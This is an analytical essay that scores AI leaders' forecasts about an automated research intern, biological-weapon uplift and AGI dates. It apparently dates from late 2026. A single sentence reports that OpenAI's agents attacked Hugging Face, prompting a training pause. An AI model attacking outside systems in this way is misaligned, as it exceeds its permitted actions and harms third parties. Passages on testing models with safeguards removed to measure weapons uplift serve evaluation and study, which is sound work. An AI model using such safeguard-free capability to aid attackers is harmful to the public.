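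Altman gave the 2028 goal in place of an AGI date. When someone asked during the livestream when AGI would happen, he said the term had become "hugely overloaded". According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, he said OpenAI would aim for the automated researcher and "define what that means" instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI.

The announcement was partly a target and partly a forecast. Altman said "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have the intern in time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, which is a weak claim, perhaps no more than an even chance. The Information nevertheless called the dates a "very specific prediction" by Pachocki. The dates were specific, but press accounts of the livestream mention no test for the intern to pass.

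### The wording in 2025 and in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI defined a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". It added that these included "tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days". The table compares this definition with the wording of the original goal.

| What the wording covers | October 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
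| Independence | "automated" | "under human direction" |
| Kind of work | "AI research" | "well-defined research tasks" |
| Level | "intern" | some tasks that take "a skilled researcher a few days" |
| Success rate | none given | none given ("can carry out") |

An automated research intern could still work "under human direction", as human interns do, though the phrase sounds like a retreat from "automated". Whether it is one depends on what the direction consists of. If a supervisor can hand over a task on Monday and read the result on Thursday, much of the work has been automated, but not if the supervisor has to step in every two hours.

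"Well-defined" narrows the goal further, because a large part of research is turning a vague question into a task someone can carry out. But interns often get projects that someone else has already defined, so this restriction is also defensible.

The task length arguably makes the goal harder, since work that takes a skilled researcher a few days could easily take an intern a few weeks. But "including" means that only some tasks need to be that long, and "can" leaves open how often the system has to succeed, so a system that finished one such task in ten would still fit the definition.

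The task length predates OpenAI's assessment of itself. A summary of the March article *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) already describes the intern as handling tasks that would take a person a few days. Pachocki said in 2025 that the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI". He may have been warning people not to expect a digital copy of a person, or only clarifying that he meant a machine.

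### What OpenAI measured

Most of the September evidence is about how much OpenAI's researchers use agents. In mid-August, the research organization ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 workdays measure how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Three agents that each spend a workday on a wrong approach still add three workdays to the total.

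OpenAI also reported more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, though it noted that its computing power had also grown a lot. Researchers were asking fewer questions in an internal help channel, and one team had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. These are signs of a useful tool, and they fit the impression that agents are good at fixing broken research infrastructure. High-level planning was only a tiny share of the agents' output.

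The most relevant evidence is how often the agents succeeded. OpenAI used another AI system to classify real sessions by outcome and by how long a person would have needed for the task, leaving out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The text gives no success rate for tasks that take a few days, which is the length used in the definition.

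By late November OpenAI had published a follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration*, that reported how often agents finished tasks on their own. Between March and October the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. That is fast progress, but in October, after the deadline, agents working alone still failed on about two out of three of the longer tasks.

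The rates vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to fix. Staff also choose what to delegate, and they may well have given the agents harder work as the models improved, in which case the rates understate the progress.

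OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team of ten would give up at most four people, then six people with agents produce about as much as ten without, which makes each person about 1.7 times as productive. These are guesses about a hypothetical trade, but they imply a much smaller speedup than the self-reports from Anthropic, where users of the best internal model estimated their speedup at about 12 times.

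### From hours to days

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, technology forecaster and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) used OpenAI's September chart to argue that agents were still far from doing research alone. He put their 80% time horizon (the task length at which they succeed four times out of five) at about 15 minutes without help.

Fifteen minutes may seem inconsistent with a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, but the two figures fit together. One common way to estimate a time horizon is to assume that the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time a task doubles in length:

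$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,\log_2 t$$

Here *p* is the success rate and *t* is the time a person would need. OpenAI's two rates for each month determine *a* and *b* if we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical values of *t* in the two groups.

| Estimate from OpenAI's rates for unaided work | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
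| Success on a task of three working days | 3% | 17% |

On these assumptions, the length of task at which agents succeed half the time more than doubled, but the length at which a manager can rely on them hardly changed, so Naam's 15 minutes still looks about right with the October data. The estimate for 80% success is shaky because it extends the curve to tasks about a tenth as long as the shortest that OpenAI's two rates cover. The estimate for three-day tasks also extends the curve beyond those rates, to longer tasks, but not as far.

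All the October horizons are far below METR's figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. METR gives models self-contained tasks with clear scoring, while OpenAI's researchers give them whatever they are working on that day. This difference makes METR's horizons less reliable for predicting when AI will do a researcher's job.

The unaided rates are a harsher test than OpenAI's definition requires. The agents did much better with help. If more than half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in March involved an intervention, their total success rate was above 26%, more than double the unaided rate. Nobody has published the rate at which human interns finish such tasks without asking for help, but it can't be very high either.

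On a charitable reading, OpenAI met its target, because its agents can carry out some well-defined research tasks, probably including a few that take days, while a researcher steers them. But someone who heard the target in October 2025 would more likely have imagined a system that could take on a few days' work and usually return something usable. If the agents manage that alone about one time in six, OpenAI probably missed its target on this stricter reading. That verdict is less certain than the strict one on Amodei's prediction about 90% of code, because it depends on an extrapolation.

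### Agents on unpublished research questions

In the summer of 2026, an outside group tested AI agents on a harder kind of research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model no longer resemble the data it was built for. Because the papers weren't public, the agents couldn't have looked up the answers or seen them in training.

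Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and got six days, $3,000 of model use, extra money for experiments and open access to the web. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors then graded the paper as if they were reviewing it for such a conference.

They rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a six-point scale. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including searching the literature, fixing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

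The agents' main weakness was judgment. They came up with hypotheses much like the authors' own, tested them on tiny or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the first results were poor. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents had to consult automated reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and continuing with the same approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

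Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one paper with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model and Codex agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but bias alone can hardly explain such low scores. However, two papers are a very small sample, and the study doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

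These failures don't refute OpenAI's claim about the intern. OpenAI claims only that its agents can do well-defined tasks, while these questions were open-ended and the original authors had spent months on them. The failures matter more for the 2028 target, since a "true automated AI researcher" would need the judgment that these agents lacked, though it's unclear how much. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended questions and how much on steadily improving a known measure, which agents already do well.

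OpenAI's staff describe a similar division of labor. According to iXBT, they said people came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, although one specialist in the first stage of training said an agent had suggested important ideas.

### Targets and self-grading

OpenAI controlled the work on the intern, so meeting the date is better evidence of its execution than of its foresight. By March 2026 the automated researcher was its "North Star", according to the summary of Heaven's article, and the company was combining its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) to build it. In the summer OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a longer pause had made it miss the September date, that would also have been weak evidence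 of how well it could predict what the technology could do.

Meeting a target is still some evidence that OpenAI can judge a year ahead what its money and staff can achieve, which companies often get wrong. But Altman made no comparable commitment when he wrote that agents might join the workforce, because the outcome depended on thousands of other companies. Success with the intern is therefore weak evidence about his forecasts of how AI will affect the economy.

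OpenAI also decided when it had met the target. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) noted that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. A self-awarded hit isn't necessarily false, but it is weaker evidence, and a simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose that an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has met its goal, and that the company would announce success 95% of the time if it had. If the definition is loose enough that it would also announce success 60% of the time when it hadn't, the announcement raises the outsider's estimate to

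$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.60} \approx 61\%.$$

If an independent grader with fixed criteria would wrongly pass only 10% of failures, the same announcement would raise the probability to 90%. The 60% is invented, but OpenAI's definition must allow many false positives, because it sets no success rate and OpenAI, which wants to pass, is the one applying it.

To its credit, OpenAI published figures that weaken its own claim, such as the share of tasks that needed help, and described its measurements as preliminary. It was less thorough in July, when it advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the 81-page safety document.

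As of early December 2026, no outside organization appears to have checked the intern claim against OpenAI's internal data. The closest equivalent is METR's review of Anthropic, published on 5 November. After about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff, METR concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the speedup as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to AI, with great uncertainty, and dismissed staff estimates of their own productivity as very weak evidence.

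Readers of the review have to trust METR's judgment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR takes no payment for such work but accepts access and free model use from the companies, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration. A company can evidently understate its own progress when reporting on risk, so outsiders can't discount every self-assessment by the same amount.

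The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that the review covers only Anthropic. A comparable check at OpenAI would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could choose fifty well-defined tasks, each estimated in advance to take two to four days, give them to both agents and human interns, and have someone grade the results without knowing who did which. Setting the same test for the 2028 target now, with a required success rate, would also make that target much harder to meet just by choosing a convenient definition.

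### Small discoveries and novel insights

Two other OpenAI forecasts for 2026 are about what AI can discover. In the June 2025 blog post in which he declared that agents had arrived, Altman wrote that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". In November 2025, about a week after the livestream, OpenAI wrote that it expected AI in 2026 to be capable of making "very small discoveries", with more significant ones from 2028. Both forecasts for 2026 run until 31 December, but a discovery before then would settle them.

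The predictions of small discoveries are closer to real forecasts than the intern target was, because OpenAI builds the systems but can't decide whether a scientific finding is true or a proof is valid. But almost any new fact could count as a very small discovery, including some that AI had already contributed to. On the most charitable reading, then, the November forecast had come true before OpenAI made it. Kirgis and colleagues list AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system that searches for better algorithms by proposing changes and scoring them automatically. Its developers reported improvements on mathematical problems.

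One of the rejected papers may even contain such a discovery. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent that studied personas found that training only on the style of such answers didn't have this effect, which the authors thought potentially interesting. The paper failed to answer its main question, but this small new result fits OpenAI's phrase quite well.

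Mathematics is a stricter test, because experts can usually agree on whether a problem is solved. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, some famous and others that few people have seriously tried. In a FrontierMath test that gave AI a fixed budget, it solved 2 of 68 Erdős problems. That is only 3%, but two solutions are enough for the forecast, which was about what AI is capable of. The test also counts failures, so we can calculate a success rate, which we can't do when a company reports only its successes.

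On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The same model was behind its claim the month before about the Navier–Stokes equations. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. A proof that passes is almost certainly valid, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript, and that the theorem is new and worth knowing. The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof could contain errors, so the 722 manuscripts shouldn't all be counted as confirmed discoveries.

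If the largest results hold up, the November forecast was too cautious, because OpenAI had expected significant discoveries only from 2028 on. A question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million reward. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes Dwarkesh Patel's remark that AI had solved one of these problems "in 88 hours", but offers no evidence that mathematicians have accepted the proof. A correct proof would be a significant discovery, but it couldn't win the prize before late 2028 because the rules require publication and then two years of general acceptance.

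The best-known example from biology is weaker. Reuters reported on 23 September that Anthropic credited Claude with helping to discover a novel enzyme system. But according to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Claude may have added something, but we can't count this as AI's discovery without knowing what the group had already worked out. This difficulty is rare in mathematics, because a solution to an open problem is new no matter who suggested the approach.

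The forecast of very small discoveries therefore came true on either reading, though it was an easy one. Altman's forecast of novel insights also came true on a charitable reading. Read strictly, "systems that can figure out novel insights" suggests a system that does so fairly regularly and in more than one field. The manuscripts with formal proofs suggest that this is probably true in mathematics, but the evidence from AI research is mostly against it. If "likely" meant 75% and the forecast counts as correct, Altman's Brier score is 0.06, and his log score is about 0.6 bits better than that of someone who said 50%. But by June 2025, a month after AlphaEvolve was announced, many people who followed the field would have said at least 75%, and he gains nothing over them.

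## Amodei, July 2023: AI could widen access to biological weapons in two to three years

Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 that some steps in causing biological harm required rare expertise, and that the AI of the day could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably" (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). He warned that a "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems he expected in two to three years suggested a "substantial risk" that AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" unless suitable safeguards were in place by then. If it could, far more people might have the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack.

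The period he named ran from 25 July 2025 to 25 July 2026, so it ended more than four months ago. He made a conditional prediction about what AI would be able to do, which he called a risk, and did not predict an attack.

Many people heard a simpler version of Amodei's prediction. Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported his fear that AI could be used to create bioweapons "in as little as two years", which omits the later end of the range and the condition. Amodei was partly responsible, because he also left out the condition in the spoken version quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*.

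Amodei's extrapolation multiplied three trends. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two to five times a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of training methods was doubling every year. Together these give growth of 5.7 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 8,000 times over two to three years. This range describes only what goes into a model. To judge how capable a model must be before it can guide a beginner through laboratory work, Amodei relied on a six-month study by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts, and he offered senators the details only in private.

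### Testing models without their safeguards

Amodei's prediction was about AI without safeguards, but he told the senators that Anthropic had already trained its current model to be less likely to answer dangerous requests and had built systems to catch users who broke its rules. Read literally, the prediction could therefore never be tested.

To get around this problem, developers also test versions of their models that rarely refuse requests. These tests show what a model could do if its safeguards were missing or failed. Protections outside the model, such as checks on who buys laboratory materials, would still be in place, so the tests are a better check of what Amodei said about AI's abilities than of what he said about how many people could carry out an attack.

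In March 2025, in the same Council on Foreign Relations interview as his forecast about code, Amodei said of level 3 on Anthropic's AI Safety Level scale (ASL-3), "We may actually hit that this year." He described an ASL-3 model as one that could let an unskilled person do things with chemical, biological or radiological weapons that would otherwise take something like a PhD in virology. He thought that without safeguards, such models would raise the number of people able to do these things from the tens of thousands to the tens of millions.

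### The developers' ratings

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time two months later, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). But Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its policy calls for the stronger protections unless Anthropic can show that a model is far enough below the threshold, which it couldn't do for Opus 4.

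OpenAI did much the same on 17 July 2025, eight days before Amodei's period began, when it treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) defines "High" as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. According to Fortune (2025), ChatGPT agent was the first product that OpenAI had rated this way.

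Seven outside experts who tried a version of ChatGPT agent without the usual refusals thought it would most help people who already had laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skills and judgment, and the model made mistakes that could delay even a fairly experienced person by months. These findings fit Amodei's description of AI in 2023 better than his forecast for 2025, though the experts also thought a persistent and resourceful beginner was a real threat.

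These ratings were precautionary, so outsiders can learn only a limited amount from them. If, for example, a company adds the stronger protections whenever it sees at least a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, then adding them shows that the company put the chance at 10% or more, but not that it put the chance above 50%. Still, both companies had decided against this step for earlier models, so their own tests must have shown some change.

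By 2026 Anthropic was using a threshold called CB-1, which is very close to Amodei's warning. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having this capability in June 2026, and Claude Opus 5 in July, just as the period was ending. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced groups, but Amodei's warning was about people who lack such resources.

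Anthropic's wording was still inconsistent in September. The summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but the detailed section says this is "difficult to say with full confidence" and describes the rating of earlier models as conservative. Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing went further. *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the filing as saying that Anthropic's best models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could give malicious actors meaningful assistance. Companies have a legal reason to describe risks strongly in such filings, since investors can sue over undisclosed dangers.

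As with OpenAI's research intern, the developers graded themselves, but here they had reasons to err in both directions. A high rating obliges a company to run filters that also block some legitimate customers, which is a reason to rate a model too low. But a high rating also makes the model sound powerful, and missing a real danger would be far worse than being too careful. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 itself. The biology experts it consulted rated how much the model helped on a scale from 0 to 4, and their median was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. One of the three chemistry experts gave it 0, meaning it was no better than a textbook or a simple web search.

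### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The best outside evidence is much less favorable to Amodei's warning. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, to complete five practical tasks. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for the skills that worry biosecurity experts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have only the internet.

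The trial nearly meets Amodei's condition, because the models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The models also included the Opus 4 series, for which Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 protections a month earlier.

The main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Specialists and superforecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without, so company heads weren't alone in expecting AI to help more than it did.

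Only nine people finished the sequence, so the result is less decisive than it looks. If AI made no difference, the chance that exactly four of the nine would come from the AI group is about 25%. If AI multiplied the success rate by 2.25, as the forecasters expected, the chance is about 7%. The main result favors "no difference" over the forecasters' view by a little more than three to one. If those were the only two possibilities, someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now give "no difference" a probability of about 77%.

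The other results were better for AI. Participants who had it did better than those without it on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. They also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked at higher rates. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have done anything from lowering beginners' chances by about a quarter to more than doubling them.

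The trial's finding that AI helped little may not hold for the models released in the following year, which could give better advice. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the RAND Corporation, a think tank, later read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Better models might still not help much if beginners mainly lacked manual skill, and participants in both groups did rate YouTube as their most useful resource.

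The problem seems to have persisted into 2026. Anthropic found that people who knew enough to challenge Mythos 5.1 were more likely to catch its errors, while others built on them, which is a serious weakness in an assistant for beginners.

The trial was also easier than reality in some ways, since participants got a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain their own materials. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and determined people could practice for much longer. The biggest limitation is that the trial ended four weeks into the period Amodei named, and no one appears to have published a comparable trial of the models available at the end of that period.

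### Why the number of attacks is the wrong measure

Amodei warned that AI could increase the number of people able to carry out a large-scale biological attack. Very few people with that ability would ever try, so the absence of any known attack of that scale with AI's help by July 2026 doesn't settle whether he was right.

Suppose that AI without safeguards had raised the number of capable people from 20,000 to 20 million, roughly the increase Amodei described in 2025, and that each had a one in a billion chance of carrying out an attack in a given year. The expected number of attacks would be

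$$20{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.02 \text{ per year}.$$

A year without an attack would then have a probability of about 98% if Amodei was completely right and almost 100% if he was completely wrong, so it would be very weak evidence that he was wrong. The one-in-a-billion figure is invented, and a much higher one would make a year without an attack stronger evidence, but nobody knows the true figure. An attack wouldn't prove him right unless investigators could show that the attackers had needed AI.

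Counting attempts at misuse has similar problems. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). These were trained people, so the cases are weak evidence about beginners. Experts also disagreed about how much the cases showed. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar quoted in Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2*, said it was impossible to tell whether the research was connected to a state weapons program. The virologist Marc Eloit had seen no case that would have been impossible without AI, though he thought AI was putting such work within reach of more people.

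### Warnings that prevent what they predict

If people heed a warning and prevent the harm, the lack of harm doesn't count for or against the speaker. A scorer has to find out what people did in response, whether they did it in time, and whether it could plausibly have prevented the harm.

Amodei asked the Senate for mandatory safety testing of new models and better security at AI companies. The companies' own safeguards arrived in time, starting with those Anthropic already had in 2023, but much of the governments' response came too late to explain a quiet year. In June 2026, a month before the period ended, he and Altman were still asking Congress for stricter legal controls on orders of synthetic DNA, according to Berliner Zeitung's *OpenAI und Claude im Biolabor*. New US rules on such orders were in the news only in November. So was Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million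 from the government and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic (Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*).

Safeguards may have prevented attacks, but testers can switch them off to measure what a model is able to do. They can therefore check the part of Amodei's warning about AI's abilities regardless of how well the safeguards worked.

### What a "substantial risk" is worth

On a charitable reading, the warning came true. Amodei said there would be a substantial risk, and by July 2026 two leading developers were treating their best models as if they could significantly help people with little training. Both companies had begun to do so slightly sooner than the two to three years he predicted.

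On a strict reading, the prediction required AI to be able to supply everything that such people lacked. The mid-2025 models evidently couldn't, since so few of the beginners who used them succeeded. It is unclear whether the July 2026 models can, because the developers' ratings are precautionary and there is no trial to check them against.

Whether the remark about ASL-3 was right also depends on how it is read. If "hit" meant that Anthropic would activate the protections, it proved right within two months, although activating them was partly the company's own decision. If it meant that an unskilled person could do an expert's work just by following a model's instructions, it was very probably wrong for 2025.

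Amodei hedged by predicting a "substantial risk", which limits how much a wrong prediction can hurt his score. If he meant 30%, his log score will be 0.4 bits worse than that of someone who said 10% if the strict version turns out to be false, and 1.6 bits better if it turns out to be true. A trial like that of Hong and colleagues could still show whether the strict version is true, as long as it used a model released before 25 July 2026 and enough beginners for more than nine of them to finish.

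## AGI dates that are falling due: Musk and Anthropic

Most AGI forecasts won't come due for years, but two of the best known will this winter. In 2025 Elon Musk said that digital superintelligence would arrive by the end of 2026 "for sure", which is 27 days away. In March of that year Anthropic told the White House that it expected what it calls powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027". If early 2027 means its first three months, Anthropic's forecast has 117 days left. Musk and Amodei have both been naming dates since 2023, so we can also check whether their predicted dates have come any closer.

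### Musk's dates since 2023

In 2023 Musk predicted "full" AGI by 2029, according to The Irish Times (2024). He brought the date forward in March 2024, when he posted that AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" and that by 2029 it would probably be smarter than all humans combined (*Elon Musk*, Inquirer.net, 2024).

A few weeks later he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". In the same interview he defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human and said it would arrive "probably next year, within two years" (HeraldLIVE's *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla’s Musk* (2024)). The latest of these deadlines was April 2026. Fortune (2024) warned at the time that Musk's forecasts were often premature, especially for products he was selling.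 He had said SpaceX would be flying to Mars by 2024, and Tesla's Cybertruck came out more than two years later than he had promised.

April 2026 passed without such an AI. *2025 in AI predictions* rates the claim "Mostly false", but adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Language models already had more factual knowledge than any single person when Musk made the forecast, so he can't have been predicting that for the end of 2025.

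In mid-2025 Musk made a more ambitious prediction than before and sounded more certain. He said digital superintelligence, which he defined as AI "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year, and if not, "next year for sure". That October he posted that Grok 5, a coming model from his company xAI, had a 10% chance of achieving AGI, and that the figure was rising. That is a surprisingly low figure, since AGI is a less demanding standard than superintelligence, which he had been sure would arrive by the end of 2026. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because another company's model or a later Grok could still reach superintelligence by then.

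Musk gave at least three more dates in 2026. In July he told The Economist that AI might surpass human intelligence within five years (Ingham (2026), in *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*). The Russian newspaper Kommersant described this forecast as AI handling any task better than a person. On 31 August he wrote that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, except work that requires "shaping atoms". Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) took this to include coding, research, writing, legal work and design. Three weeks later he expected AI to surpass people in all fields by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest (Jin (2026), in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*).

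| When Musk spoke | What AI would do | Deadline | Time until the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Reach "full" AGI | 2029 | about 6 years |
| March 2024 | Be smarter than any single human | end of 2025 | 22 months |
| April 2024 | Be smarter than any one human | around the end of 2025 | 21 months |
| Mid-2025 | Be smarter than any human at anything | end of 2026 | about 18 months |
| July 2026 | Do any task better than a human | July 2031 | 60 months |
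| August 2026 | Do anything digital at a superhuman level | end of 2027 | 16 months |
| September 2026 | Surpass people in all fields | end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | 15 to 27 months |

Excluding the July forecast, which covers physical tasks and allows much more time, the time left until Musk's deadline shrank only slightly. Between March 2024 and the end of August 2026, nearly 30 months, his deadline moved 24 months later, or about ten months per year. If it kept moving at that rate, it would not arrive until late 2033. Measured to the outer limit he gave in September, the time left had grown.

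The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI companies, thinks Musk repeated the 2024 forecast with a later date. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) says he twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars and got no reply. His description of the forecast is mostly fair, though Musk narrowed the August claim to digital work, and "anything digital" is in some ways harder than being smarter than any one person.

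### Musk's announcement that superintelligence is here

On 22 November 2026 Musk stopped giving a date and posted that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he didn't name a model or offer evidence. He was replying to a comment about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that an Anthropic researcher had just solved with Claude.

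The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that robots can't do what an untrained eight-year-old can. These are good objections to the word "superintelligence" in general, but weaker ones to Musk's forecast from 2025, which was about *digital* superintelligence. A better objection is that AI still fails at plenty of digital work, including most of the longer research tasks that OpenAI's agents attempt alone.

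Musk's other statements also count against him. Less than three months before the announcement, he expected superhuman digital ability to take until the end of 2027. AzerNEWS's *Elon Musk predicts humanoid robots will surpass human capabilities* reproduces another post, from late November, in which he wrote that superintelligence and robots "will vastly outperform humans in all fields", in the future tense and without a date.

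On a strict reading, his "next year for sure" is therefore on track to be wrong. On the most charitable reading, AI only has to beat every human at some important intellectual task, and the Riemann proof may be enough. But he defined superintelligence with the words "at anything", and if they meant "at something", a chess program would have qualified decades ago.

### How to count a repeated forecast

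If a scorer counted every statement in the table as a separate prediction, Musk would be marked wrong twice for 2025 because he gave an interview a few weeks after his post. People who talk to more journalists would get worse records for the same belief. Scoring only the latest date would be too lenient, because a speaker who moves his deadline every year would never be marked wrong.

A better method is to score stretches of time. For each calendar year, the scorer takes the probability that the speaker gave for that year before it began, on the assumption that the event had not yet happened. The probability that it hasn't happened by the end of 2026 is then a product:

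$$P(\text{not by end of 2026}) = P(\text{not by end of 2025}) \times P(\text{not in 2026} \mid \text{not by end of 2025})$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log scores for the separate years add up to exactly the score of one forecast covering the whole period. No error counts twice, and every new year for which the speaker makes a confident claim has its own cost. (Brier scores don't add up this way.)

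Suppose that Musk's "probably" in 2024 meant 70% and his "for sure" in 2025 meant 95%, while a rival gave 10% for each year. If superintelligence doesn't arrive by New Year's Eve, the difference between them is

$$\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.3} + \log_2\frac{0.9}{0.05} \approx 1.6 + 4.2 = 5.8 \text{ bits}.$$

The April 2024 interview adds nothing to the total because it covers the same period as the March post. Most of the loss comes from the phrase "for sure". If that had meant 99%, the total would be about 8 bits.

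This sum measures how much worse Musk's dates were than the rival's. His two misses probably come from one mistaken belief about how fast AI improves, so they aren't independent, and the whole series should count as a single case in a list of predictions on different subjects. The slip factor should likewise start from the first near-term date. Musk predicted 22 months in March 2024, and almost 33 have passed, so the factor is at least 1.5.

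### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

Amodei's dates have moved much less than Musk's, but the event and the confidence have changed along the way.

| When | What would arrive | Period | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | A model that seems like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | August 2025 to August 2026 | no figure |
| October 2024 | Powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest | "could" |
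| March 2025, submission to the White House | Powerful AI | late 2026 or early 2027 | "expect" |
| March 2025, interview | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners | March 2027 to March 2029 | 70% to 80% |
| Early 2026 | A "country of geniuses in a data center" | early 2027 to early 2029 | about 50% |
| Early 2026 | The same | by early 2036 | 90% |

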